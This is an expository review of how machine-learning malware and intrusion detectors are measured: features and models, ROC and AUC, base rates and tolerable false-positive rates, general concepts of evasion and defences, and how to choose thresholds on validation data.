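# Measuring robust security classifiers at operational false-positive rates

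## Scores, thresholds and evasion

A security classifier is a program that sorts incoming items, such as files, email messages or software packages, as malicious or benign (harmless). Antivirus products and spam filters both contain one. Older antivirus tools rely on signatures, which are hand-written rules that each match a small family of known malware and usually miss anything new. Since at least 2001, researchers have therefore used machine learning to train classifiers on large collections of files already labeled as malicious or benign.

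A trained classifier gives each file a score, and its operator picks a threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. With a lower threshold, the classifier catches more malware but also flags more harmless files. Its performance therefore depends on the threshold, and so does its robustness to attackers who disguise malware to evade it. Most published measurements of both concern Windows programs.

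### From file to verdict

Windows programs use the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file starts with headers that the operating system uses to load it, followed by sections containing code, data and resources such as icons. A static detector reads all this without running the program. Dynamic analysis instead runs the program inside an instrumented virtual machine and records what it does. This takes much more computation, and some malware detects the virtual machine and changes its behaviour. Static detection cannot be perfect, because no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it is malicious, but it takes little computation and classifies a file before it runs.

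*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), which introduced a widely used public dataset of Windows files, includes the record of one program that first appeared in January 2017. The program is 33,334 bytes long, runs from the command line, imports 41 functions from libraries and has no digital signature. It is unlabeled in the dataset, so it can serve as an example of the unknown file that a detector has to classify.

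The first kind of detector begins by turning the program into features, which are numbers that experts have chosen as informative. EMBER has eight groups of features. Five come from parsing the file: general properties such as size, the headers, the imported functions, the exported functions and the sections. The other three need no parsing: counts of each byte value, a measure of how random the bytes look in different stretches of the file, and statistics on readable text. Programs import different numbers of functions under different names, but the model must receive a list of fixed length, so Anderson and Roth's software uses hashing, a calculation that assigns every function name to one of 1,024 slots. Two names can land in the same slot, which loses some information. Each file becomes a vector of 2,351 numbers. The current version of the features, *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues,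 2025), has 2,568, with additions such as details of the digital signature and parsing warnings.

Boosted decision trees then turn the vector into a score. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests on the features, such as whether the file is larger than a certain size or the code section is more random than a certain value. Each chain ends in a leaf that holds a small positive or negative number. Training builds the trees one after another and fits each to the errors left by the earlier ones. The model adds up the leaf values and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Anderson and Roth used 100 trees with 31 leaves each. On their test files, a threshold of 0.871 flagged fewer than 0.1% of the benign files and about 93% of the malicious ones. With that threshold, the detector would flag the 33,334-byte program if it scored 0.90 but not if it scored 0.85, even though 0.85 is much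 closer to the malicious end of the scale.

The second kind of detector doesn't use expert features. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) introduced MalConv, a neural network that takes the raw bytes of a file as input, up to about two million in the usual version. It first replaces each byte with a short learned vector, because the numerical closeness of two byte values means nothing in itself. The same byte may be part of a letter, an instruction or an icon. The network then applies 128 learned filters to successive stretches of 500 bytes, of which the program from 2017 has about 67. Max-pooling keeps only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the file, and the last layers convert these 128 values into a score. This design suits PE files because their contents can be in almost any order and the one revealing passage may occur only once, so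 an average over the whole file would dilute it.

Researchers have since tried deeper convolutional networks and, as *Bytes to Threats* (2026) recounts, transformers, the architecture behind large language models, but the trees have kept up. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 detectors on the same files and ranked them by the average of four measures: performance on files from the training period, performance on later files, resistance to attack, and speed. Trees on EMBER features came first. MalConv matched them on files from the training period but fell well behind on later files and under attack. The trees were the only feature-based model among the 30, so the ranking is stronger evidence for this detector than for feature-based detectors in general.

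### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Once a threshold is set, every file falls into one of four groups. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp et al., 2020) gives an artificial example in which a detector catches 99% of malicious items and flags 1% of benign ones, with 100 benign items for every malicious one. For 10,100 files, this gives the following counts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
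|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 99 (true positives) | 1 (false negative) | 100 |
| Benign files | 100 (false positives) | 9,900 (true negatives) | 10,000 |

The usual measures all come from these four numbers:

- The true-positive rate (TPR), or detection rate, is the share of malicious files that the detector flags: 99 / 100 = 99%. Many papers use the word recall for it.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign files that the detector flags: 100 / 10,000 = 1%.
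- Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 99 / (99 + 100) = 49.7%.
- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: (99 + 9,900) / 10,100 = 99.0%.
- F1 combines precision and TPR in their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR), which stays low if either of them is low. Here it is 0.66.

The detector in the table has an accuracy of 99%, but about half of its alarms are false. Each false alarm either blocks a harmless program or takes up somebody's time, and Raff and colleagues cite an estimate that fully analyzing a single program can take more than ten hours. At ten hours each, the 100 false alarms would take 1,000 hours to analyze, in exchange for detecting 99 pieces of malware. Worse, a detector that never raises an alarm would score slightly higher on accuracy. It would classify all 10,000 benign files correctly and all 100 malicious ones incorrectly, for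 an accuracy of 10,000 / 10,100, which is one more correct verdict than the detector in the table.

TPR is computed only from malicious files and FPR only from benign ones, so neither changes when the mix of files does. Precision and F1 depend on both kinds of file and fall as malware becomes rarer. An F1 score from a test with equal numbers of malicious and benign files is therefore a poor guide to performance where nearly everything is benign. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from the leading security conferences and found that more than half used unsuitable performance measures, at least in part.

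The table describes one threshold. Lowering the threshold from the top of the scale produces a series of such tables, each with its own FPR and TPR. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every malicious file above every benign file has an AUC of 1.

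AUC is useful for comparing how well models rank files, which is what matters to an analyst who works through a queue starting with the most suspicious file. It can be very misleading for a detector with a fixed threshold, because it gives equal weight to every false-positive rate (FPR) from 0 to 100%, most of which are too high to use in practice. The part of the curve below an FPR of 0.1% can add at most 0.001 to the area, so a detector that caught no malware until its FPR reached 0.1%, and all of it from there on, would have an AUC of 0.999.

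Real results show the same compression on a smaller scale. Anderson and Roth compared their trees with a MalConv network that they had trained on the files behind the same dataset:

| Detector | AUC | TPR at FPR below 0.1% | TPR at FPR below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on EMBER features | 0.9991 | 93.0% | 98.2% |
| MalConv | 0.9982 | 92.2% | 97.3% |

Both detectors come within 0.002 of a perfect AUC, and both miss at least 7% of the malware at the stricter setting. On newer files, from September to December 2024, the baseline trees of Joyce and colleagues caught 94.48% at an FPR of 1%, so they missed more than one malicious file in twenty at an AUC that still exceeded 0.99. (The paper gives it as 0.9949 in one place and 0.9969 in another.)

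AUC also doesn't measure whether the threshold is well placed. Raff and colleagues saw this when they added a penalty to MalConv's training that was meant to stop it from memorising its training files. On one test set, accuracy with malicious and benign files weighted equally rose from 83.3% to 88.1%, while AUC rose only from 98.4% to 98.5%. The network ranked files almost exactly as before. They thought the penalty had mainly improved the fit between the scores and the decision threshold. Arp and colleagues recommend computing the area under the ROC curve only up to the highest false-positive rate that an operator could tolerate. Reporting the TPR at a stated FPR is simpler.

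### Evasion

All the figures so far describe files that nobody had altered to fool the detector being tested. Evasion means changing a malicious file so that its score drops below the threshold but the file still works. The attacker controls the file but not the detector. In the setting that *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) defines for Android apps, the attacker cannot change the trained model or the software that extracts the features.

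Attacks on malware classifiers differ from attacks on image classifiers, where much of the theory originated, because the altered file has to keep working. An attacker can slightly change any pixel of a photograph and still have a photograph, but changing arbitrary bytes of a program will often make it crash. A set of feature values that the model would misclassify may also not match any possible program. Herzog and colleagues therefore treat attacks on the feature values alone as a theoretical upper bound and run their own tests on real apps.

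Evasion is possible because a detector classifies a file by features that correlate with malice in its training data, and an attacker can change many of those features without altering the malicious function. More than twenty years ago, Lowd and Meek found that adding words typical of legitimate email could get a spam message past a filter. A model that adds up evidence for and against malice can classify a file as benign even when all the evidence of malice is still present. Max-pooling of the kind MalConv uses preserves strong signals, but it does not prevent evasion by itself, because later layers may still treat some of those signals as evidence that the file is benign.

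Evasion depends heavily on how much the attacker knows. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and model design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can only submit files and see the response, which may be the score or, in the harder case for the attacker, only the verdict. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as which features the detector uses. An attacker may also prepare a file against a substitute model and hope that it deceives the real one. This works often enough that researchers study it as a separate problem.

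Researchers differ on which attacker to test against. Arp and colleagues advise white-box tests where possible, following the principle from cryptography that a system should be secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Ponte and colleagues ran only black-box attacks that use the detector's scores, so that their benchmark could cover more kinds of detector. The limited evidence about real attackers suggests that they use simple methods. NIST describes a study in which researchers found 100 evasive samples among 4,600 that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple image edits rather than attacks computed against the model. Still, a black-box test can only give an optimistic figure for robustness, because an attacker who knows more can do everything a black-box attacker can.

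Whatever the attacker knows, they only have to lower a file's score to just below the threshold. A malicious file that scores 0.95 must drop by about 0.08 to evade a detector with a threshold of 0.871, but by 0.45 if the threshold is 0.5. Raising the threshold to reduce false positives therefore also reduces the drop an attacker needs. As a result, the attack success rate (the share of previously detected files that get through after alteration) and the robust TPR (the share of all malicious files still flagged after the attack) mean little without the false-positive rate at which they were measured.

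Defences against evasion have a poor record in machine learning generally. NIST reports that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and that Tramèr and colleagues later defeated 13 published defences with attacks designed for each one. Four families of defence matter for malware. Adversarial training adds correctly labelled evasive versions of malicious files to the detector's training data. Constrained models restrict the form of the detector. A monotone detector's score, for example, can never fall when somebody adds content to a file. Certified defences come with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the verdict. They typically classify many partial or randomly altered copies of the file and take a majority vote. Ensembles combine the outputs of several models, in the hope that a file altered to evade one will not evade the rest.

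According to NIST, adversarial training and the main certified methods inherently trade accuracy for robustness. In a malware detector, lower accuracy means more missed malware, more false alarms or both, and the threshold determines how the loss is split between them.

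## Why security detectors must run at very low false-positive rates

An operator can tolerate only a very low false-positive rate, because nearly everything a security detector examines is benign. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) worked out what this means for intrusion detection systems, which search a network's activity logs for signs of a break-in. The same reasoning applies to programs that classify files.

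### Axelsson's argument

Axelsson's example is a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users, whose computers write about 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, so only 20 of the million records belong to an attack. The detector can raise a false alarm on any of the other 999,980 records, so false alarms grow with benign activity. The site has a single security officer, who probably has other duties and can examine only a limited number of alarms.

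The weakest part of the argument is its estimate of how many false alarms the officer would tolerate. Nobody had run experiments on this in computer security, so Axelsson turned to studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. They suggested that most people would lose all faith in a device by the time half of its alarms were false. He therefore treated one false alarm for every real one as a generous limit.

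The officer wants to know how likely an alarm is to be real, which is the detector's precision. Bayes' rule gives it from the TPR, the FPR and the base rate p, which is the share of all items that are malicious. Out of N items, pN are malicious, and the detector flags TPR × pN of them. The other (1 − p)N are benign, and it flags FPR × (1 − p)N of those. Dividing the real alarms by all alarms makes N cancel out:

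precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

When p is tiny, 1 − p is almost 1, so at least half of the alarms are real only if the FPR is no higher than about p × TPR. At Axelsson's site, p is 0.00002, so even a detector that caught every attack would need an FPR of about 0.002% or less to meet that condition. At an FPR of 0.001%, two-thirds of its alarms would be real, and if it caught only 70% of attacks, 58% would still be real. But if the FPR rose to 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms would be real even with perfect detection. Precision at such a site depends far more on the FPR than on the TPR.

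Axelsson grouped every ten records into one event, which makes 100,000 events a day, so an FPR of 0.1% means about 100 false alarms a day alongside two real ones. One person could perhaps read them all, but Axelsson expected that person to stop caring about the alarms after finding almost nothing for long enough.

People misjudge tests for rare conditions because they ignore the base rate. "The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection" gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Somebody who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

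The argument depends on what counts as one item, as Axelsson acknowledged. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, repeated the exercise for a large network, counting each packet as one item. He used a published figure of 2.5 terabytes of incoming traffic a day, or about 120 million packets an hour. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.37% of them, which he considered typical of the better research systems, it would raise about 442,700 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handled 12 alarms an hour, the network would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift.

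No organisation would have its analysts read a separate alarm for every packet, and Erbacher notes that analysing whole sessions is less of a problem. He also cites a survey in which 37% of large enterprises reported more than 10,000 alerts a month, or about 14 an hour. Of those alerts, 64% were redundant, so merging repeated alarms helps a lot. But merging would have to remove all but about one in 30,000 alarms to get from 442,700 an hour to 14.

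### Precision and daily alarms for files

Malware detectors usually classify files. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that benign files on a network outnumber malicious ones by 80 to 1. At that ratio, a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% raises an average of 0.9 real alarms and 0.8 false ones for every 81 files, so its precision is 0.9 / 1.7, or 53%. The table below gives the precision at lower FPRs, and for a network where only one file in 10,000 is malicious. All figures are for a detector with a TPR of 90% in an organisation that sees a million new benign files a day.

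| FPR | False alarms a day | Precision at 80 benign files per malicious one | Precision at one malicious file in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 53% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 92% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99% | 47% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 99.9% | 90% |

The number of false alarms is the same in both cases, but their effect on the queue is very different. At 80 to 1, the organisation also receives 12,500 malicious files a day, and the detector flags 11,250 of them. Most alarms are then real even at an FPR of 1%, but there are far too many for people to read, so the organisation has to block files automatically. With one malicious file in 10,000, there are only about 90 real alarms a day, and at an FPR of 0.1% people have to find them among 1,000 false ones.

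At Erbacher's figure of 12 alarms an hour, 1,000 false alarms would take ten people a full working day, 100 would take one person a day, and ten would take one person 50 minutes. These times cover only a first look at each alarm.

The formula also shows why an operator may not notice evasion. Suppose attackers halve the TPR from 90% to 45% at the lowest FPR in the table. The detector would still raise ten false alarms a day, and with one malicious file in 10,000, precision would drop only from 90% to 82%. Most alarms would still be correct, but the detector would miss more than half of the malware.

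Stamp (2022), in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, trained models to recognise malicious uses of programs that come with Windows, such as its certificate manager, from the commands that start them. The models had an average precision of 99.8% in tests, but on a live stream of commands from many client machines they produced far more false positives than he had expected, which he attributed to the base rate. He had balanced his data with synthetic malicious examples, which makes precision much higher in tests than in use. A detector with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 0.2% has a precision of 99.8% when half of the commands are malicious, but only about 5% when one in 10,000 is.

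Many reports from practitioners use "false-positive rate" for the share of alarms that are false, which is 1 minus the precision. Nguyen and colleagues write that incident response teams often deal with rates above 50%. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (Raff, Filar and Holt, 2020) puts the figure at over 20% of alerts, and half in some organisations. Both papers cite a 2020 industry survey. Neither figure means that detectors flag a fifth or half of all benign files. In the table's right-hand column, a detector with an FPR of only 0.01% produces more false alarms than real ones. Research papers are inconsistent too. Erbacher found "false alarm rate" used for several quantities, including the share of attacks that a detector misses.

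Real attacks can make up an even smaller share of alerts than Axelsson feared. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, cite measurements from one security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them were true attacks, or between two and 13 a day. Another 49% were correct matches on activity that had a legitimate business reason, so a detector can work as designed and still waste an analyst's time.

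### What operators and testers tolerate

Malware researchers have not agreed on a maximum false-positive rate (FPR). Nguyen and colleagues found published work with targets from 0.1% down to 0.00002%, a 5,000-fold range. They say that production systems need an FPR of 0.1% at most and preferably 0.001% or less, although they cite no survey of operators for these figures. An organisation with a million new benign files a day would get 1,000 false alarms a day at 0.1% and ten at 0.001%.

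Antivirus tests offer firmer limits on false positives, because vendors that exceed them lose certificates or awards. According to Virus Bulletin's *VB100 for vendors*, a Windows security product can earn the organisation's certificate only if it flags at most 0.05% of clean test cases. In March 2026 the clean set held 100,000 program files, according to the vendor Emsisoft, so the limit allowed 50 false alarms. Emsisoft reports that its product raised none and detected 97.8% of the malware.

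Virus Bulletin has relaxed its demands on detection more than its demands on false alarms. An older eWeek report describes a test that required products to detect every malicious file on a standard list with no false alarms. Version 1.3 of Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Methodology* required 99.5% detection and an FPR of at most 0.05%. Version 1.4 lowered the pass mark for detection to 75%, with grades above it, but kept the FPR limit at 0.05%. That limit is a minimum standard, and it would allow 500 false alarms on a million new benign files a day.

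AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) covers 20 consumer products, which raised between two and 54 false alarms each, with an average of 14. The testers lower a product's award if it raises more than ten. Their published results don't give the size of the clean set, so readers can't convert these counts into FPRs. F-Secure and TotalAV protected against 99.98% of the 10,000 malicious files, the highest rate in the test, but lost the top award because each raised 19 false alarms. Kaspersky reached 99.97% with two false alarms, while Panda had the most false alarms and the second-lowest protection rate. Vendors can evidently keep false alarms low without giving up much protection against common recent malware, but each product combines several detection methods, so the test doesn't show how any single classifier would perform.

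### Blocking and alerting

The tolerable FPR also depends on what happens after an alarm. A false alarm takes a few minutes to dismiss if an analyst reads it first, but if the product blocks the file automatically, it stops somebody's program before anyone can correct the mistake. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) warns that even a single customer report can cause substantial engineering and support work, and that false positives sometimes lead to data loss or make a system unavailable.

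Suppose a false alarm costs c, a missed attack costs m, and a file has probability q of being malicious. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − q) × c, and not raising one has an expected cost of q × m, so an alarm is worth raising when q exceeds c / (c + m). If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as an analyst's first look, an analyst should look at any file with more than about a 0.1% chance of being malicious. If wrongly blocking a file costs 100 times as much as that look, the product should block only files with at least about a 9% chance. The detector therefore needs a higher threshold for blocking than for alerting, which gives blocking a lower FPR.

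One detector can both issue warnings and block files automatically. *SkillGate* (2026) presents a scanner for malicious instruction files that AI coding agents load. It separates the overall FPR from the "block-grade" FPR, the share of benign files that receive a warning severe enough for automatic blocking. The scanner flagged an average of 17 of 1,500 benign files, or 1.13%. Another tool flagged only 11, but mainly because it rarely flagged anything, so a low FPR is worth little unless the detector also catches malicious files.

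Some authors accept many more alarms to avoid missing an attack. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports only 1.24 false alarms a day in a company trial of a malicious-package detector tuned to an FPR of 10%. Such a high FPR is reasonable where few new items arrive, since the analyst's workload depends on the number of alarms. For the organisation in the table, the same rate would mean 100,000 false alarms a day. The cost calculation above assumes that an analyst always has time to review another alarm. Once the queue is full, each additional false alarm delays or displaces a real alarm. Supporters of higher rates sometimes reply that analysts can dismiss most false alarms at a glance, but Erbacher says nobody has validated this.

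The FPR also counts every benign file equally, whether it is an obscure tool or a program with millions of users. AV-Comparatives grades each false alarm by how many people probably use the file, from fewer than a hundred to hundreds of thousands or more, but doesn't base its ratings on this grade alone. The testers reason that a detection rule that flags a rare program today may flag a common one tomorrow. That is a good reason to fix every false alarm, but some still do more harm than others. An operator deciding whether to block automatically needs to know which files the detector flags as well as how many.

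### Filtering and patching false alarms

Much of Axelsson's argument concerns the alarms that reach people, but a classifier's alarms often pass through other checks first. AV-TEST's *Endurance test do security packages constantly generate false alarms* explains that when a security product doesn't recognise a file, it checks an online allow-list, a database of known benign files. AV-Comparatives notes that products can have higher FPRs when they are offline and can't access these lists. The classifier inside a product may therefore run at a higher FPR than the product as a whole.

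A classifier can run at a higher false-positive rate (FPR) if later checks filter its alerts, but how much higher depends on the share of false alarms that survive those checks. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of a million benign files, and a second detector examines only those 10,000. If the second detector wrongly flags 1% of them, 100 false alarms remain, for an overall FPR of 0.01%. But these are the benign files that look malicious, so the second detector may well do worse on them than on ordinary files. If it wrongly flags 20%, 2,000 false alarms remain and the overall FPR is 0.2%. An allow-list has a similar weakness, since it cannot clear benign files that are too new or too rare to be on it.

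The second check also lowers detection. If the first detector catches 95% of malware and the second confirms 95% of that, the overall TPR is about 90%. Attackers also have to evade only one of the two detectors, and the second can examine only a limited number of files. *Silent Blindness* (2026) studies malware detectors built into computer hardware and assumes that software verifies every program the hardware flags. In this design, a missed detection is a security failure, while a false alarm only adds overhead. The paper still classes a large rise in false alarms as denial of service, because it overwhelms the verification stage.

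Filters that suppress false alarms can also help attackers. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of hand-written rules for searching security logs. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, which tells the rule to ignore a particular program or situation. Maintainers added exclusions 5.4 times as often as they removed them, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later. Exclusions lasted about as long on rules that were the only ones covering an attack technique as they did on other rules.

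The danger depends on how the exclusion identifies what to ignore. An attacker needs special privileges to put a file in a protected Windows folder, but if the exclusion gives only a filename, the attacker can use that name. Of the exclusions that referred to file locations or names, an ordinary program could satisfy 64.1% by choosing its filename. An allow-list that stores a cryptographic fingerprint of each file avoids this problem, but the fingerprint changes whenever somebody edits the file.

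Allow-lists are almost useless for Microsoft Office documents, because a document's fingerprint changes every time somebody saves an edit. Raff, Filar and Holt worked on a detector for macros, the small programs inside these documents. In use, it kept flagging 58 harmless files, mostly from two commercial financial tools that customers considered essential. Raising the threshold could not solve this, because some of the files scored close to 100%. Waiting for the vendor to retrain the model could take weeks or months.

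Their solution was to patch the detector on the customer's side with a passive-aggressive update. A version of MalConv turns each file into a list of numbers x, and a final layer multiplies them by weights w and adds up the results to give the score w · x. A positive score means malicious. When the customer reports a false alarm, the update makes the smallest change to w that gives this file a score of −1, safely on the benign side:

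new w = w − ((1 + w · x) / ‖x‖²) × x

Here ‖x‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in x. If the file scored 0.5, the update would lower its score by exactly 1.5. The scores of files with similar contents move in the same direction, so one correction can clear several false alarms, which a list of fingerprints cannot do. A malicious file reported as harmless could do real damage, so the method also estimates how much each correction would hurt the model overall and can reject the correction.

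The researchers presented the 58 files in 200 random orders. The detector made an average of 2.5 errors, and never more than five, before it classified all the remaining files correctly. Most of the files came from two tools, so a more varied set would probably need more corrections.

The patches also affected detection on other files. Before patching, the model caught 58% of malicious documents at an FPR of 0.1%. After patching, at the same threshold, the FPR fell to about 0.001%, but the TPR fell to 28%. Lowering the threshold until the FPR returned to 0.1% restored the TPR to 58% without bringing back any of the 58 false alarms. This recalibration needs a large collection of benign files, so the customer would send the changed weights to the vendor and get a new threshold back.

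Even then, the patched model was much weaker than the boosted trees already in production, which caught 99.65% of malicious documents at an FPR of 0.09% but flagged all 58 harmless files. Raff, Filar and Holt therefore suggest switching to the patched model only for customers who encounter these files. Those customers would lose about 41 percentage points of detection, but the researchers consider that better than having them turn the detector off.

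## Setting a false-positive rate and checking that it holds

An operator who can accept an FPR of 0.1% must set a threshold to meet that limit before the files to be classified arrive. The limit is the target FPR, and the share of new benign files that the detector then flags is the realised FPR. The two are rarely equal. Nguyen and colleagues found that the usual way of testing malware detectors hides the difference.

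### Choosing the threshold in advance

Researchers usually scored all their test files, drew the ROC curve and read off the TPR at the FPR they wanted. With 100,000 benign test files and a target of 0.01%, this means picking a threshold that ten of those files exceed. A vendor can't do that, because it would need the scores of benign files that its customers haven't received yet. In every earlier malware paper that Nguyen and colleagues knew of, the researchers either made this mistake or didn't explain how they chose the threshold. This was true of the evaluations published with EMBER2018 and with SOREL-20M, a dataset of nearly 20 million Windows files.

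The valid procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the labelled files into training, validation and test sets, and train the detector on the training set.
2. Score the benign validation files and choose the threshold that gives the target FPR on them.
3. Freeze the threshold and apply it to the test files.
4. Report the realised FPR and the TPR together.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the two procedures on three combinations of model and dataset. At the same realised FPR, the TPRs could differ by more than 30% in relative terms, and the error generally grew as the FPR fell. A 30% relative error would turn a TPR of 60% into 42% or 78%. The neural network trained on SOREL-20M had the smallest errors, partly because that dataset has 2.5 million validation files and 4.2 million test files. When the researchers discarded most of the validation files, the errors grew and the lowest FPRs became impossible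 to estimate. Results from a very large dataset can therefore understate the error that the invalid procedure causes on smaller ones.

The mistake has continued since the 2021 paper. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, audited the released code of nine intrusion detectors that analyse how processes, files and network connections interact. Four of them used the test labels to choose the trained model or the threshold. The paper on MAGIC, one of the four, describes a threshold based on the benign false-positive rate, but the released code picks the threshold that reaches a certain TPR on the test data. When Moon and colleagues stopped using test labels to decide which stage of training to evaluate, a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1 fell by 0.16 to 0.33, although the order of the detectors stayed the same.

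Some developers set the target as a number of false alarms. *ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (2026) describes a detector for attackers who search a company's directory of users and machines. Its developers chose the threshold that caught the most attacks on validation data while averaging fewer than one false positive per customer per day. At that threshold, the detector caught 57% of the attacks. The 57% comes from the same data used to choose the threshold, so it still needs the check in steps 3 and 4.

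### A combined score

Reporting two rates makes it harder to rank detectors, because one may catch more malware and also exceed its target. Nguyen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for any overshoot from the TPR:

C = TPR − max(realised FPR − target FPR, 0) / target FPR

They give the example of a detector with a TPR of 90% and a realised FPR of 0.11%. If the target was 0.1%, the overshoot is a tenth of the target and C is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the target was 0.01%, the overshoot is ten times the target and C is 0.9 − 10 = −9.1.

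The score has two weaknesses. It doesn't penalise a detector whose realised FPR is below the target, even though a lower threshold could have caught more malware. It also gives a detector that flags nothing a score of 0, which is higher than any negative score. On EMBER2018 at a target of 0.01%, for example, a logistic regression model with an ordinary threshold flagged no files, so it outscored three adjusted versions that exceeded the target and got negative scores. Two of those adjusted versions were worse than having no antivirus, because they caught only about 0.01% of the malware and flagged about 0.08% of the benign files. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless argue that the adjusted versions are preferable, since flagging nothing is equivalent to having no antivirus. The combined score is a useful summary, but readers also need the detection rate and the FPR.

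### Results on SOREL-20M

Harang and Rudd (2020), in *SOREL-20M*, released trained baseline models with their dataset. There were two kinds, a neural network and boosted trees, and both use EMBER features. Each came in five versions trained from different random starting points. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the scores of the five versions to form an ensemble, chose one threshold per target on the validation files, and got these results on the test files:

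| Target FPR | Neural networks: TPR | Neural networks: realised FPR | Trees: TPR | Trees: realised FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 0.87% | 80.6% | 1.18% |
| 0.1% | 94.4% | 0.097% | 52.6% | 0.149% |
| 0.01% | 90.2% | 0.0089% | 23.0% | 0.0043% |
| 0.001% | 80.2% | 0.00042% | 9.9% | 0.00039% |

The two ensembles have AUCs of 0.998 and 0.984, but at the strictest target one catches eight times as much malware as the other. The result also qualifies the ranking by Ponte and colleagues, in which trees on EMBER features came first but were the only feature-based model. In this comparison, the trees did much worse than a neural network using the same features.

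The trees also missed two of their targets. A target of 0.1% allows 2,834 false positives among the 2,834,441 benign test files, but the trees produced about 4,230. If the files were independent, the count would rarely vary by more than about 100 by chance, so the benign test files must have scored higher as a group than the benign validation files. The overshoot reduces the combined score from 0.53 to 0.03. The invalid procedure would have hidden all this by giving an FPR of exactly 0.1%, with a TPR no higher than 52.6%, at a threshold that nobody would have chosen in advance.

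Averaging several versions of one model helped most at low FPRs. Across the models and datasets, the median relative improvement was 0.6% in accuracy and 0.4% in AUC, but 11% in the area under the part of the ROC curve up to an FPR of 0.1%. On SOREL-20M at an FPR of 0.001%, Nguyen and colleagues reported an expected TPR of 80%, compared with 69% for previous methods. An ensemble can therefore be worthwhile without very different models, contrary to what researchers had generally assumed. Very different models are often slow, while five versions of a fast model may still be fast enough for antivirus software, even though they take five times the computation.

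An ensemble also gives some indication of when its average score is unreliable. Its members may disagree about a file, usually because the training data contained few files like it. This is called epistemic uncertainty. Or each member may itself be unsure and give a score near the middle of the scale, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. Nguyen and colleagues added both to the score:

adjusted score = average score + w₁ × epistemic uncertainty + w₂ × aleatoric uncertainty

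They chose the weights w₁ and w₂ on the validation files to maximise the TPR at the target FPR, and also tried two more flexible formulas. For the trees at a target of 0.1%, the simplest formula lowered the realised FPR from 0.149% to 0.109%, and the flexible ones lowered it to 0.097%, which met the target. Detection improved very little. The TPR rose by less than one percentage point for the trees, and from 80.2% to at most 80.5% for the neural networks at a target of 0.001%.

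The gain looks larger on EMBER2018, where the TPR of a tree ensemble rose from 48.9% to 51.4% at a target false-positive rate of 0.01%. False positives among the 100,000 benign test files also rose, from eight to nine. Some of the gain may therefore come from a less strict operating point, but there are too few false positives to tell.

### How many benign files are needed

The strictest way to choose a threshold from validation data is to use the highest score of any benign file. Suppose there are n benign files with independent scores, and the true FPR must stay below a limit a. Let s be the score that exactly a share a of all benign files exceed. The threshold is too low only if it falls below s, which requires every one of the n validation files to score below s. Each does so with probability 1 − a, so all of them do with probability (1 − a)ⁿ. To keep this risk to at most d, the number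 of files must satisfy:

n ≥ ln(d) / ln(1 − a)

For 95% confidence, d is 0.05. A limit of 0.1% then requires 2,995 benign files, and a limit of 0.001% requires about 300,000.

A detector that uses these minimum numbers will be stricter than necessary. A new benign file is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking of old and new scores, so its score exceeds the previous maximum with probability 1/(n + 1). With 2,995 files, the expected FPR is 0.033%, a third of the limit. The operator would miss some detections in exchange for the guarantee.

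Some intrusion detectors use the highest validation score as their standard threshold. Moon and colleagues point out that the amount of validation data then determines the false-positive rate, even if nobody intended it to. When they kept only a sample of one trained detector's validation data, the median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464, although the model and its scores on the test data hadn't changed.

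*Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) gives the general form of this calculation. Neyman-Pearson classification means catching as many malicious items as possible while keeping the FPR below a fixed limit. Ordinary training minimises a weighted sum of both kinds of error, which does not ensure that the FPR stays below that limit.

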